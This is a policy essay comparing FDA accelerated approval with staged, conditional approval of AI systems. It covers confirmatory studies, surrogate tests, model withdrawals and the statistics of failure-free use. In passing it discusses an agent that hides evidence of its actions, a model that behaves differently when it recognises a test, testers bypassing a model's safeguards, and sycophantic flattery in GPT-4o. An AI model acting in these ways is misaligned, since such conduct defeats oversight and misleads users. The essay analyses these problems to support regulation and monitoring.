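Confirmatory trials often stall because approval makes it harder to recruit patients. Someone who can get a new drug from their doctor has little reason to join a trial that may assign them to a placebo or an older treatment. The lymphoma drug Folotyn received accelerated approval in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Doctors began using it in ordinary care, recruitment grew harder, and the drug changed owners. Its new trial is due to finish in 2030, 21 years after approval. Safety studies can also enroll patients slowly. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the FDA ordered a study of the autoimmune drug Tavneos in 2021, and that the study had enrolled 21 of a planned 300 patients by autumn 2025.

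In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). Its most important change to accelerated approval is that the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. The agency can also set enrolment targets and deadlines, and companies must report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year. If a company neglects its trial, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug's approval.

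Under the FDA's draft guidance from January 2025, a trial is "under way" if it has a realistic completion date, the company has shown it can meet that date, and the first patients have enrolled. If recruitment is likely to drop sharply after approval, the agency may require full enrolment first. It allows exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that depend on a future event such as an epidemic.

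The FDA may choose not to use these powers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* (2025) points out that the act doesn't oblige the agency to require every company to have a trial under way. Experts at a National Academies meeting wanted the agency to explain each exception publicly, according to Citeline's *US FDA Should Explain Why An Ongoing Trial Is Not Required*.

FDA data on cancer drugs support the reform. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* gives an average time to conversion to regular approval of 3 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval, and 4.9 years when it started later. Tibau and colleagues found a wider gap, with medians of 2.78 and 5.59 years.

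Much of that gap is arithmetic. Suppose a trial takes four years. If it begins a year before approval, the drug is on sale without proof for three years. If it begins 18 months after approval, about the median delay in one study that IntuitionLabs cites, the drug is on sale without proof for five and a half years. The new requirement can therefore shorten the unproven period either by making companies start sooner or by making patients wait longer for approval. Companies may also start trials early for the drugs they believe in most, which would make early starts look more effective than they are.

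Confirmatory trials were starting earlier even before Congress acted. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis in which the share of cancer approvals with a confirmatory trial under way rose from 63% in 1992–2013 to 85% in 2014–2024, and most of the later period came before the reform. Drugs approved since the reform have had less than four years to produce results, so it is too soon to know whether it has shortened the wait for results.

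The FDA has also made at least one large exception. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 living Americans, before the company began enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive only if the drug was approved. If the FDA had strictly required enrollment to begin before approval, patients might have had neither the drug nor the trial.

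Withdrawals have become much more common, but the trend began before the reform. Kaltenboeck and colleagues write that the FDA withdrew six cancer indications between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. The FDA's *Withdrawn*, its list of cancer indications that have lost accelerated approval, puts the change slightly earlier, with six withdrawals up to 2013, none for the next six years, and 25 between February 2020 and November 2024. Sixteen of those 25 came before Congress passed the act. The FDA could already achieve a great deal by asking companies to withdraw. In 2021 it publicly reviewed a group of immunotherapy drugs whose trials had failed, and several companies gave up their indications voluntarily.

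### Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto

Companies have contested a proposed withdrawal only three times. The table measures each dispute from the FDA's proposal to the final withdrawal.

| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | Withdrawal | Length of dispute | Confirmatory evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | February 2008 | November 2011 | 11 months | No survival benefit |
| Makena, preterm birth | 2011 | April 2023 | 30 months | No benefit to newborns |
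| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | February 2021 | February 2024 | 7 months | More deaths than on the comparison drug |

Avastin delayed the growth of breast tumours, the surrogate measure, but patients did not live longer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues link this to deaths caused by the treatment. A surrogate such as tumour growth measures only the hoped-for benefit, whereas survival reflects both benefit and harm. Avastin kept its approvals for other cancers.

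Makena's case became the standard argument for reform. The FDA granted its manufacturer a public hearing, but the hearing still had no date when Beakes-Read and colleagues published their analysis in 2022. Pepaxto's case, the first contested one under the new procedure, took less than a quarter as long as Makena's. This comparison somewhat overstates the reform's effect, because Pepaxto appeared to kill patients, which made the dispute easier to end than one over a drug that appeared to be ineffective.

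In all three cases, the dispute lasted only about a fifth to a quarter of the time the drug held its approval. Makena held its approval for 12 years, and the formal dispute lasted two and a half years. Most of the delay came earlier, while the company ran its trial and the FDA decided what to do about the result. A quicker withdrawal procedure is useful, but an earlier trial could save more time.

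### Ocaliva and Elevidys

Trials sometimes produce evidence that people can reasonably dispute. The FDA granted Ocaliva accelerated approval in 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. In the confirmatory trial, patients on the drug did no better than other patients in the trial on deaths, liver transplants and related outcomes. They did better than untreated patients whose records came from outside the trial, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

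European regulators revoked Ocaliva's authorisation in 2024. In the United States, an advisory committee voted that the data did not support full approval, and the FDA refused to grant it. But the agency left the drug on the market while it considered more data, even though some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. In 2025, after finding further safety problems, the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw Ocaliva, and the company agreed. The withdrawal took effect on 24 November, more than nine years after approval.

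Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. Patients lack a protein called dystrophin, and Elevidys makes their cells produce a shortened version. Its maker, Sarepta, had already won a disputed approval using dystrophin as the surrogate. In 2016 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Sarepta's drug Exondys 51 after it raised dystrophin to less than 1% of the normal level, although key agency staff thought it would take at least 10% to make a benefit likely. Exondys 51 still had only accelerated approval in August 2026.

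The FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval in 2023 for young children who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, children on Elevidys gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and children on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Children on the drug improved more on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could stand up. But the trial was not designed to support conclusions about those measures, and when researchers check several, one or two will often look good by chance.

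Parents and patient groups argued that even small gains matter to a child who is losing the ability to walk. Although the trial had missed its main goal, it led the FDA to widen use of the drug in June 2024. The agency granted full approval for patients who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not.

Several patients then died of acute liver failure. In 2025 the FDA, under new leadership, demanded that Sarepta stop all shipments of Elevidys, without going through the usual withdrawal procedure. Families campaigned to get it back, and the agency allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk. It formally removed the indication for other patients in January 2026. Elevidys was still on sale in July, though its revenue was falling (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

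The FDA changed course on Elevidys twice, neither time because of new efficacy data. Patients receive this gene therapy as a single infusion, so they can't stop taking it as they could a tablet. Nearly 1,000 people had received it by the time of ICER's report, and withdrawing it from the market would not have reversed their treatment.

### What early access gained and cost

The strongest argument for accelerated approval is that it gave patients early access to drugs that turned out to work, including HIV medicines and Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck says the pathway made its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had gained 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. That averages about three and a half months per patient, though it's likely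 that some patients gained far more and many gained nothing.

However, another study that ICER cites found that 17% of Medicare patients who received a cancer drug under accelerated approval got one that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew. These patients often had an alternative. Al-Faruque describes research on several cancers in which more than a quarter of patients received drugs that later failed, instead of standard care. An unproven drug may be a reasonable gamble for someone with no other treatment, but a patient who gives up an effective treatment for one can lose months of life, even if the new drug has no dangerous side effects.

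The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the government health programmes for older and poorer Americans, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose promised confirmatory trials were overdue. Some of those drugs may have worked, but nobody could tell which without the trial results.

Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports that doctors prescribed several cancer drugs less after a negative confirmatory trial. Finishing a trial can therefore protect patients before the FDA completes any formal withdrawal.

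### What the pathway defers

Accelerated approval postpones proof that a drug benefits its patients, along with some knowledge of its harms. The FDA acknowledges that the trials behind an accelerated approval are generally smaller or shorter than usual and may provide less information about rare or delayed side effects. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, drugs approved through the FDA's faster routes more often need new warnings or other safety measures later. The cancer drug Tazverik had been on sale for six years when researchers running its confirmatory trial noticed that some patients were developing new blood cancers. Its maker withdrew it in March 2026.

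By law, the pathway is open only to drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, so the people who bear that risk are already gravely ill and stand to gain if the drug works. As with any other drug, the FDA must also weigh the benefits against the known risks before approving it.

The confirmatory trials in accelerated approval, like the rofecoxib trials, depend on any harm from the drug being limited to the people who take it. Accelerated approval was not designed to postpone finding out whether a product could cause mass harm.

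## What would conditional approval of an AI system require?

To apply conditional approval to AI, a regulator would have to decide what it is approving, what evidence justifies a first release, and what each later stage permits. It would also have to require the developer to complete a study by a deadline, and have a way to take the system off the market. Governments have so far adopted only some of these parts.

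GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the problem as an evidence dilemma, in which regulating early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to disclose evidence about their safety practices and lets government bodies check it. Conditional approval would go further by making wider release depend on that evidence.

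### Stages of release

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that looks after other firms' servers by installing updates, fixing faults and changing settings. A staged approval might look like this:

| Stage | Who can use the agent | What the developer must show first | Can anyone reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, on isolated machines | What the agent can do at its most dangerous; that thieves would struggle to copy it | Yes, unless the agent has got out |
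| Selected partners | A few dozen vetted firms | Complete logs of internal use, with every serious incident explained | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Limited access | Several thousand customers, with a person approving risky changes | A rate of harm below a limit fixed in advance; a confirmatory study under way | Yes, with some disruption |
| General access | Anyone, through the developer's own service | A completed confirmatory study | Yes, but many users will depend on it |
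| Open weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Acceptable behaviour even after outsiders remove the safeguards | No |

Conditional approval should cover internal use because a model can do harm before it has any customers. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, a failed drug usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model or build a similar one. They therefore ask whether developers should need approval for some activities before release, such as a large training run.

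The stages expand both the agent's powers and its number of users. An agent with ten customers and full control of a power company's servers could do more damage than one with a million customers and permission only to read files. Where possible, the regulator should expand either powers or users at one time, not both, so that if harms increase, it will know which change to reverse.

The first release also requires a list of the harms to look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are immature, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Benefits are hard to define too, and AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* reports no consensus on what efficacy means for AI. For the server agent, a regulator could count outages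 and measure repair times. No single measure would work for a model that also writes poems and gives medical advice, which is a good reason to approve particular uses, as the FDA approves a drug for particular indications.

Deadlines would have to be much shorter than for drugs. The US developer Anthropic released four versions of its most capable model, Mythos, between April and November 2026, so a four-year study would end long after customers had switched to newer versions. If every new version reset the deadline, a developer could also postpone the study forever by releasing often. The regulator could prevent this by setting a single deadline for the stage, regardless of how many versions are released during it. For example, the developer might get six months of limited access, after which permission lapses unless some version has completed the study.

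Approval that lapses in this way would resemble Europe's one-year authorisations for medicines. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot initiative with a similar time limit. A state commission would issue annual certifications to frontier AI companies and could revoke a certification. In limited circumstances, it could also delay an expansion of a system's capabilities.

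### What would count as a confirmatory study

The confirmatory study would have to measure harm in real use against a comparison group. The developer of the server agent could recruit 200 customers and randomly assign half of them to the new agent and half to an older one that already has general access. Before the study starts, the developer would publish which version it is testing, which incidents count as serious and what result would be a failure. An outside body would hold the data, so that nobody could leave out inconvenient cases, as the VIGOR article did.

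Suppose the older agent causes a serious incident, such as deleting data or entering a system without permission, in 4 of every 10,000 tasks. The regulator wants the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of tasks needed in each group is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0012}{0.0004^2} \approx 59{,}000$$

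where $p_1$ is 0.0004 and $p_2$ is 0.0008. If each customer gives the agent 20 tasks a day, each group reaches that number in about a month. The true requirement would be higher, perhaps several times higher, because tasks at the same firm resemble one another. Even so, the study would take months, while many confirmatory drug trials take years.

The study could also measure how many harms go unnoticed, which drug regulators can rarely do. Staff would plant 100 known harms in the agent's logs without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers found 80 of these and 40 real incidents, staff would estimate that about 50 real incidents had occurred. This correction works only if the planted harms are about as hard to find as the real ones, and a misaligned agent that hid evidence of its actions would make the real ones harder to find.

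A successful result would apply only to the tested version with the same tools and permissions, so it would not justify giving the agent new powers. It would also cover only harms common enough to appear in tens of thousands of tasks.

### Test results as surrogate endpoints

Nobody can complete this study before the agent is in use, so the regulator has to use test results to decide on first release. These results are surrogate endpoints, because the regulator infers from the agent's good behavior on 5,000 simulated servers that it will behave well on real ones.

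To check whether test scores predict safety after release, evaluators could record the scores of perhaps twenty models before release, then measure how often each causes serious incidents on comparable tasks. If the models with better scores cause fewer incidents, the test has some predictive value. These models would provide less evidence than twenty independently developed ones, though, because a handful of companies build most of them in similar ways.

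As with drug surrogates, a correlation would not be enough, because a developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions like those in the test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell note that this can happen by accident when test material gets into the training data. Evaluators would also have to compare two copies of a model, one with extra safety training and one without. The test is a good surrogate if the training reduces incidents in use by about as much as the change in score predicted. Evaluators would have to repeat this comparison for new generations of models, which may be better at recognising a test.

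Tests of a model's abilities deserve more trust than tests of its behaviour. If skilled testers with good tools can't get a model to break into a server, even with its safeguards off, ordinary users probably can't either. A model that could break in but doesn't during a test is much less reassuring, because it may behave differently in other settings.

OpenAI had a relatively harmless surrogate failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its standard tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. It released the update anyway and began to remove it three days later, after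 users found the model absurdly flattering. The earlier limited release had partly measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor surrogate for detecting flattery.

OpenAI could discover this mistake because sycophancy was common and visible. For a catastrophe, evaluators have no outcomes to compare with test scores, so they can't validate a surrogate this way. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for AI.

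### Staged release from 2019 to 2026

Developers began releasing language models in stages before any regulator asked them to. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest version because of worries about fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two recent graduates had published a replica of the full model. OpenAI published the model's weights at every stage, so it could have paused further releases but not withdrawn earlier ones. The lack of strong evidence was also hard to interpret, because OpenAI could not see what people did with their copies.

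Developers have more control when they keep a model on their own servers. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a group of partners it called Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations, and Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's capabilities. The company said it did not plan to make this version generally available. But in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said its eventual goal was the safe deployment of such models at scale.

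Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it chose partners for whom an attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This was a sensible way to get flaws repaired, but it could teach Anthropic little about how the public would use the model, because security teams at large organisations would use it very differently from a teenager trying to break into a school network.

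On 9 June Anthropic released a public version called Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this came less than three months after the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic based the wider release on new safeguards that blocked hacking and sensitive biological questions, so the partners' good record with a less restricted model was only indirect evidence that Fable 5 was safe.

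Anthropic has since made the two levels of access a lasting arrangement. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model with two sets of safeguards, offered as Fable to everyone and as Mythos to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Records like these could supply the exposure figures that a confirmatory study needs.

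Google DeepMind also limited its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected users in October 2026, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index of AI capability. Google could close those users' accounts if something went wrong. Google can use their experience to decide whether to widen access, but outsiders can judge that decision only if Google publishes what it learned.

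The Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights 12 days later, on 4 November. That was enough time to notice an obvious fault, but hardly enough to investigate a subtle one before publishing the weights, which can't be undone. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, published by The Next Web, reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This precaution suits open weights because users can't switch it off as they might a filter, though they could try to retrain the model. It lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous Kimi model's 33%.

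### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approval regulation of frontier AI existed in 2024, but think those conditions could develop. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop are more confident. In *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, they propose FDA-style approval gates at several points in the AI supply chain and want developers to bear the burden of proving safety.

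A regulator needs a stable product to approve. A drug is a particular molecule, but a developer or customer can change an AI system by retraining it, connecting it to new tools, or putting it inside software that lets it work through long tasks alone. Any of these changes can create new risks. Even approving a fixed set of weights would be too vague. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, which makes them different products for safety purposes.

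The regulator could approve a whole configuration, including the weights, safeguards, tools and permissions, and list the changes that require a new review. The customer deploying the system often makes those changes, so it would help to regulate deployers as well as developers, as Stein and Dunlop propose. But according to Carpenter and Ezell, deployers often lack the expertise for rigorous testing, and developers may not give them the information they need.

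Varied products also make reports hard to pool. A thousand uneventful months at online shops are poor evidence that the server agent is safe in a hospital. If the developer hosts the agent, its logs can show which version, tools and permissions each customer used, so analysts can compare customers with similar setups. But each group then has less data, so a harm takes longer to detect.

The objection about harms that spread is harder to answer. A patient who takes an unproven drug accepts most of the risk, but if the server agent breaks into another company's network, the victims may never have heard of the agent. AI Now distinguishes the organisations that use an AI system from the people they use it on, who often have less power. Releasing the agent to only 50 customers also doesn't limit the harm to those customers if it can attack other machines or copy itself onto them. The regulator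 would have to restrict the agent's network access as well as its sales, and test whether those restrictions work.

Drug regulators have some experience with products that could spread disease, such as certain biological medicines. Carpenter and Ezell point out that specialists in infectious disease know many of the warning signs to look for. AI evaluators have no comparable list. Carpenter and Ezell also think common international rules matter more for AI than for medicines, because a dangerous model released in one country could harm people in others. As an encouraging precedent, they cite European drug regulators, which once had weaker standards than the FDA and gradually moved towards the American ones instead of competing to be the most lenient.

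Their final objection is that regulators may not see the tests. A company could develop a model without telling the regulator, disclose only some of its results, or modify the model after the regulator has reviewed it. Banks face much closer supervision. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. However, large training runs are hard to hide from the data centres that host them, and those data centres could be required to report them.

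Stein and Dunlop propose giving regulators and independent evaluators direct access to models and safety evidence. However, evaluators' independence takes some effort to maintain. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation group METR, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they want to keep working with, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Government testing doesn't guarantee that the results will be made public. In 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

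Carpenter and Ezell reply to all four objections that regulators can learn. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and lighter rules for AI could produce the tests and institutions that stricter rules would need. They also identify this plan's weakness, which is that the worst failures may be hard for society to recover from. Congress could strengthen drug law after the sulfanilamide deaths because the country was otherwise intact.

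### Withdrawing an AI system

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within a day, whereas disputed drug withdrawals have taken months or years. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that day (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

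The government acted because outside testers had bypassed the safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more powerful model's full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and argued that other available models could find the same vulnerability. It also warned that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all of the industry's new releases. But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

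Both positions have some merit. If the safeguards were the reason for allowing general access, a serious way around them was a reason to reconsider that access. But a regulator should state beforehand how serious a failure must be to prompt this, and the order relied on nationality, which had little to do with whether the model was safe.

The models returned in stages. Fortune reported that on 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. The government lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic agreed to further security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with stricter safeguards, which passed some requests to an older and weaker model. Some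 users complained that it now blocked basic biology questions and routine coding.

Users may resist a withdrawal even when a replacement is available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had come to treat it as a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. The company had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because of an urgent danger, so it could reverse the decision fairly easily. A regulator trying to remove a dangerous model could face the same pressure, as the FDA did from families who wanted Elevidys back.

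A condition of approval could reduce that pressure by requiring the developer to keep an earlier approved model ready to take over and to let customers move their data to it. Firms that use the system for essential work would practise switching to the earlier model, since a regulator has a strong reason to leave a faulty server agent running if a hospital can't operate without it.

Conditional approval doesn't work for open weights. A regulator can order websites to remove the files and forbid companies to use them, but it can't find every private copy. Approval to publish weights is therefore permanent in practice, whatever a later confirmatory study shows.

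The European Union can withdraw AI models from its market, but it does not require approval before release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes these powers. A restriction could end a hosted model's lawful sale in Europe, but the Commission has to find a reason to act after release, when it will probably have less bargaining power.

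California's proposals cover more of the process. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed legislation to certify independent organisations that assess AI models, according to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He then convened four experts, whose advice led to recommendations on 18 November. Under these recommendations, summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let officials cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

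Other recommendations address the weaknesses in outside testing by having California license auditors and possibly assign them to companies, instead of letting companies choose. Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. These measures would give the state much of the evidence that conditional approval needs, but they would amount to conditional approval only if a failed test stopped a developer from moving to the next stage.

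The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to contain its system. Large developers would have to demonstrate beforehand that they can shut their models down. The recommendations are not yet law, though governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. A realistic shutdown demonstration would have to include copies running at customers' sites and on rented computers, because those would keep running after the developer switched off its own servers.

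## How much safety can failure-free use demonstrate?

Suppose the AI agent that looks after other firms' servers completes its limited release without a serious incident. The developer shows the regulator a record of a million clean tasks and asks for general access, where customers will give the agent a billion more. That record rules out much less than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

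Let $p$ be the agent's true rate of serious failure per task. It completes one task without failing with probability $1-p$, so if tasks are independent of one another, it completes $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

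Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if an agent completes a million tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 per million. The agent may be much safer than that, but the record can't rule out that rate, and at that rate the agent would fail about 3,000 times in the next billion tasks.

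The same rule applies to drug trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

A regulator can also start with an acceptable failure rate and calculate how many failure-free tasks are needed to demonstrate it. If a failure loses a customer an afternoon's work, 3 failures per million tasks may be acceptable. For a catastrophic failure, the regulator might instead accept at most a 1% chance of one in the next billion tasks. The failure rate could then be at most 1 in 100 billion, and demonstrating that would take 300 billion tasks without a failure, which is 300 times the number in the planned release.

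### Predicting the next stretch of use

The rule of three identifies the failure rates that would have made a clean record surprising, not the probability that the agent is safe. To put a probability on future failures, an assessor needs a prior, meaning a judgement of how likely each failure rate was before the agent did any work. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the record.

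The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean tasks, the weight on a failure rate $q$ is proportional to $(1-q)^n$. Averaging the chance of $m$ more clean tasks over those weights gives

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } m) = \frac{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n+m}\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n}\,dq} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

The server agent has completed a million tasks without a failure ($n$), so its chance of completing a billion more ($m$) without one is about 0.1%. Its chance of completing another million without a failure is 50%. If the regulator wants a 95% chance of no failure, it can allow about 53,000 more tasks, roughly a nineteenth of the number already completed.

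A uniform prior is pessimistic. It puts half its weight on failure rates above 50%, though nobody would release an agent that failed so often, and only a millionth of its weight on rates below 1 in a million. An assessor with good reason to expect a very low rate could choose a prior with more weight on low rates and get a more favorable result, but the improvement would come from that reason rather than from the million tasks.

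Failure-free use is weak evidence of safety over much larger amounts of use, because a trial is unlikely to reveal failures that are rare relative to its length. An agent that fails once per million tasks on average has a 37% chance of completing a million-task trial without failure, and a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next million tasks. An agent that fails once per 100 million tasks has a 99% chance of passing the same trial, but would fail about ten times on average in the next billion tasks. The trial can hardly distinguish this agent from one that never fails.

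### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) recounts how civil aviation rules came to require that the probability of catastrophic failure be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to demonstrate this. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

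Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that nobody could establish strong confidence in such a low failure rate before an aircraft entered commercial service, and Butler and Finelli argued the same in a separate paper that year. Engineers couldn't convincingly show that complex software was free of faults. Nor could they test it for long enough to show that any remaining faults would almost never cause a catastrophe, because software much worse than the requirement could still pass every test its maker could afford.

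Western aviation regulators therefore ask manufacturers to show that they followed demanding development practices, rather than to prove statistically that design faults are rare. Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good production together with independent checks, including statistical testing, although the systems it assesses this way usually have other layers of protection behind them. Bishop and colleagues point out that machine learning makes this route harder because it undermines the established methods for checking that conventional software meets its specification.

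Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier, a company would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Lesser crashes are much more common than deaths, so companies can usefully estimate their rate far sooner.

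Other evidence can reduce the amount of failure-free driving needed. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that 69 million miles would be enough if the assessor were already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. That judgement would replace about 200 million miles of driving, so the assessor would need very good grounds for it.

### How far a rollout may expand

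Bishop and colleagues suggest that an assessor who can't establish the failure rate for a system's whole life may still be able to say how much more the system can be used before the risk of a first failure exceeds an agreed limit. They call that amount of use the "confidence horizon", and extending it after each period of failure-free use "confidence bootstrapping".

The assessor starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault, in which case it will never fail through a fault of its own. Suppose development records and testing justify a 90% probability that the server agent has no such fault. The remaining 10% is the chance that it has one, and nobody knows how often that fault would cause a failure.

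The method assumes the worst possible failure rate, which is one just low enough for the fault to have gone unnoticed so far. A fault that caused frequent failures would probably have appeared already, and one that causes a failure once in a trillion tasks poses little threat over the next few million.

Suppose the agent has completed its first million tasks without a failure and the regulator is considering another 5 million. The worst rate is then about 0.37 failures per million tasks. A faulty agent with that rate had a 69% chance of completing the first million without failing, so by Bayes' theorem the clean record reduces the probability of a fault from 10% to about 7%. If the agent is faulty, it has an 84% chance of failing during the next 5 million tasks. The overall risk of a failure in those tasks is therefore 7% times 84%, or about 6%.

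If the limit is 5%, the assessor needs a prior confidence of about 92%. If the agent completes the 5 million tasks without a failure, its record grows to 6 million tasks, which supports another 30 million. Each failure-free stage multiplies the total by six, so four stages would take the agent from 1 million tasks to more than a billion.

The table uses Bishop and colleagues' figures for 95% confidence that no failure will occur. The last two columns show how long a year without failures would support further use. The first of these assumes that monthly use stays constant, and the second assumes that it grows by the same amount every month.

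| Prior confidence in no dangerous fault | Further tasks after 1 million clean ones | Further time, constant use | Further time, steadily growing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10 million | 10 years | 28 months |
| 92% | 5 million | 5 years | 17 months |
| 82% | 1 million | 1 year | 5 months |
| 72% | 500,000 | 6 months | 12 weeks |
| 50% | 200,000 | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 7% | 40,000 | 2 weeks | 1 week |

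Growth shortens the horizon in calendar time because a larger fleet reaches the supported amount of use sooner. If a record supports $k$ times as much future use as past use, a clean period of length $t$ supports a further $kt$ at constant use, but only $(\sqrt{k+1}-1)\,t$ if use grows steadily from zero. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then expands its fleet. Adding ten vehicles a month cuts the horizon to 10 months, while adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

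Use of popular AI systems can grow faster than this. If use doubles every month, total use grows sixfold in about 2.6 months, so even with 92% prior confidence, the horizon stays at 2.6 months no matter how long the system runs without failure. The regulator would have to limit growth to extend the horizon.

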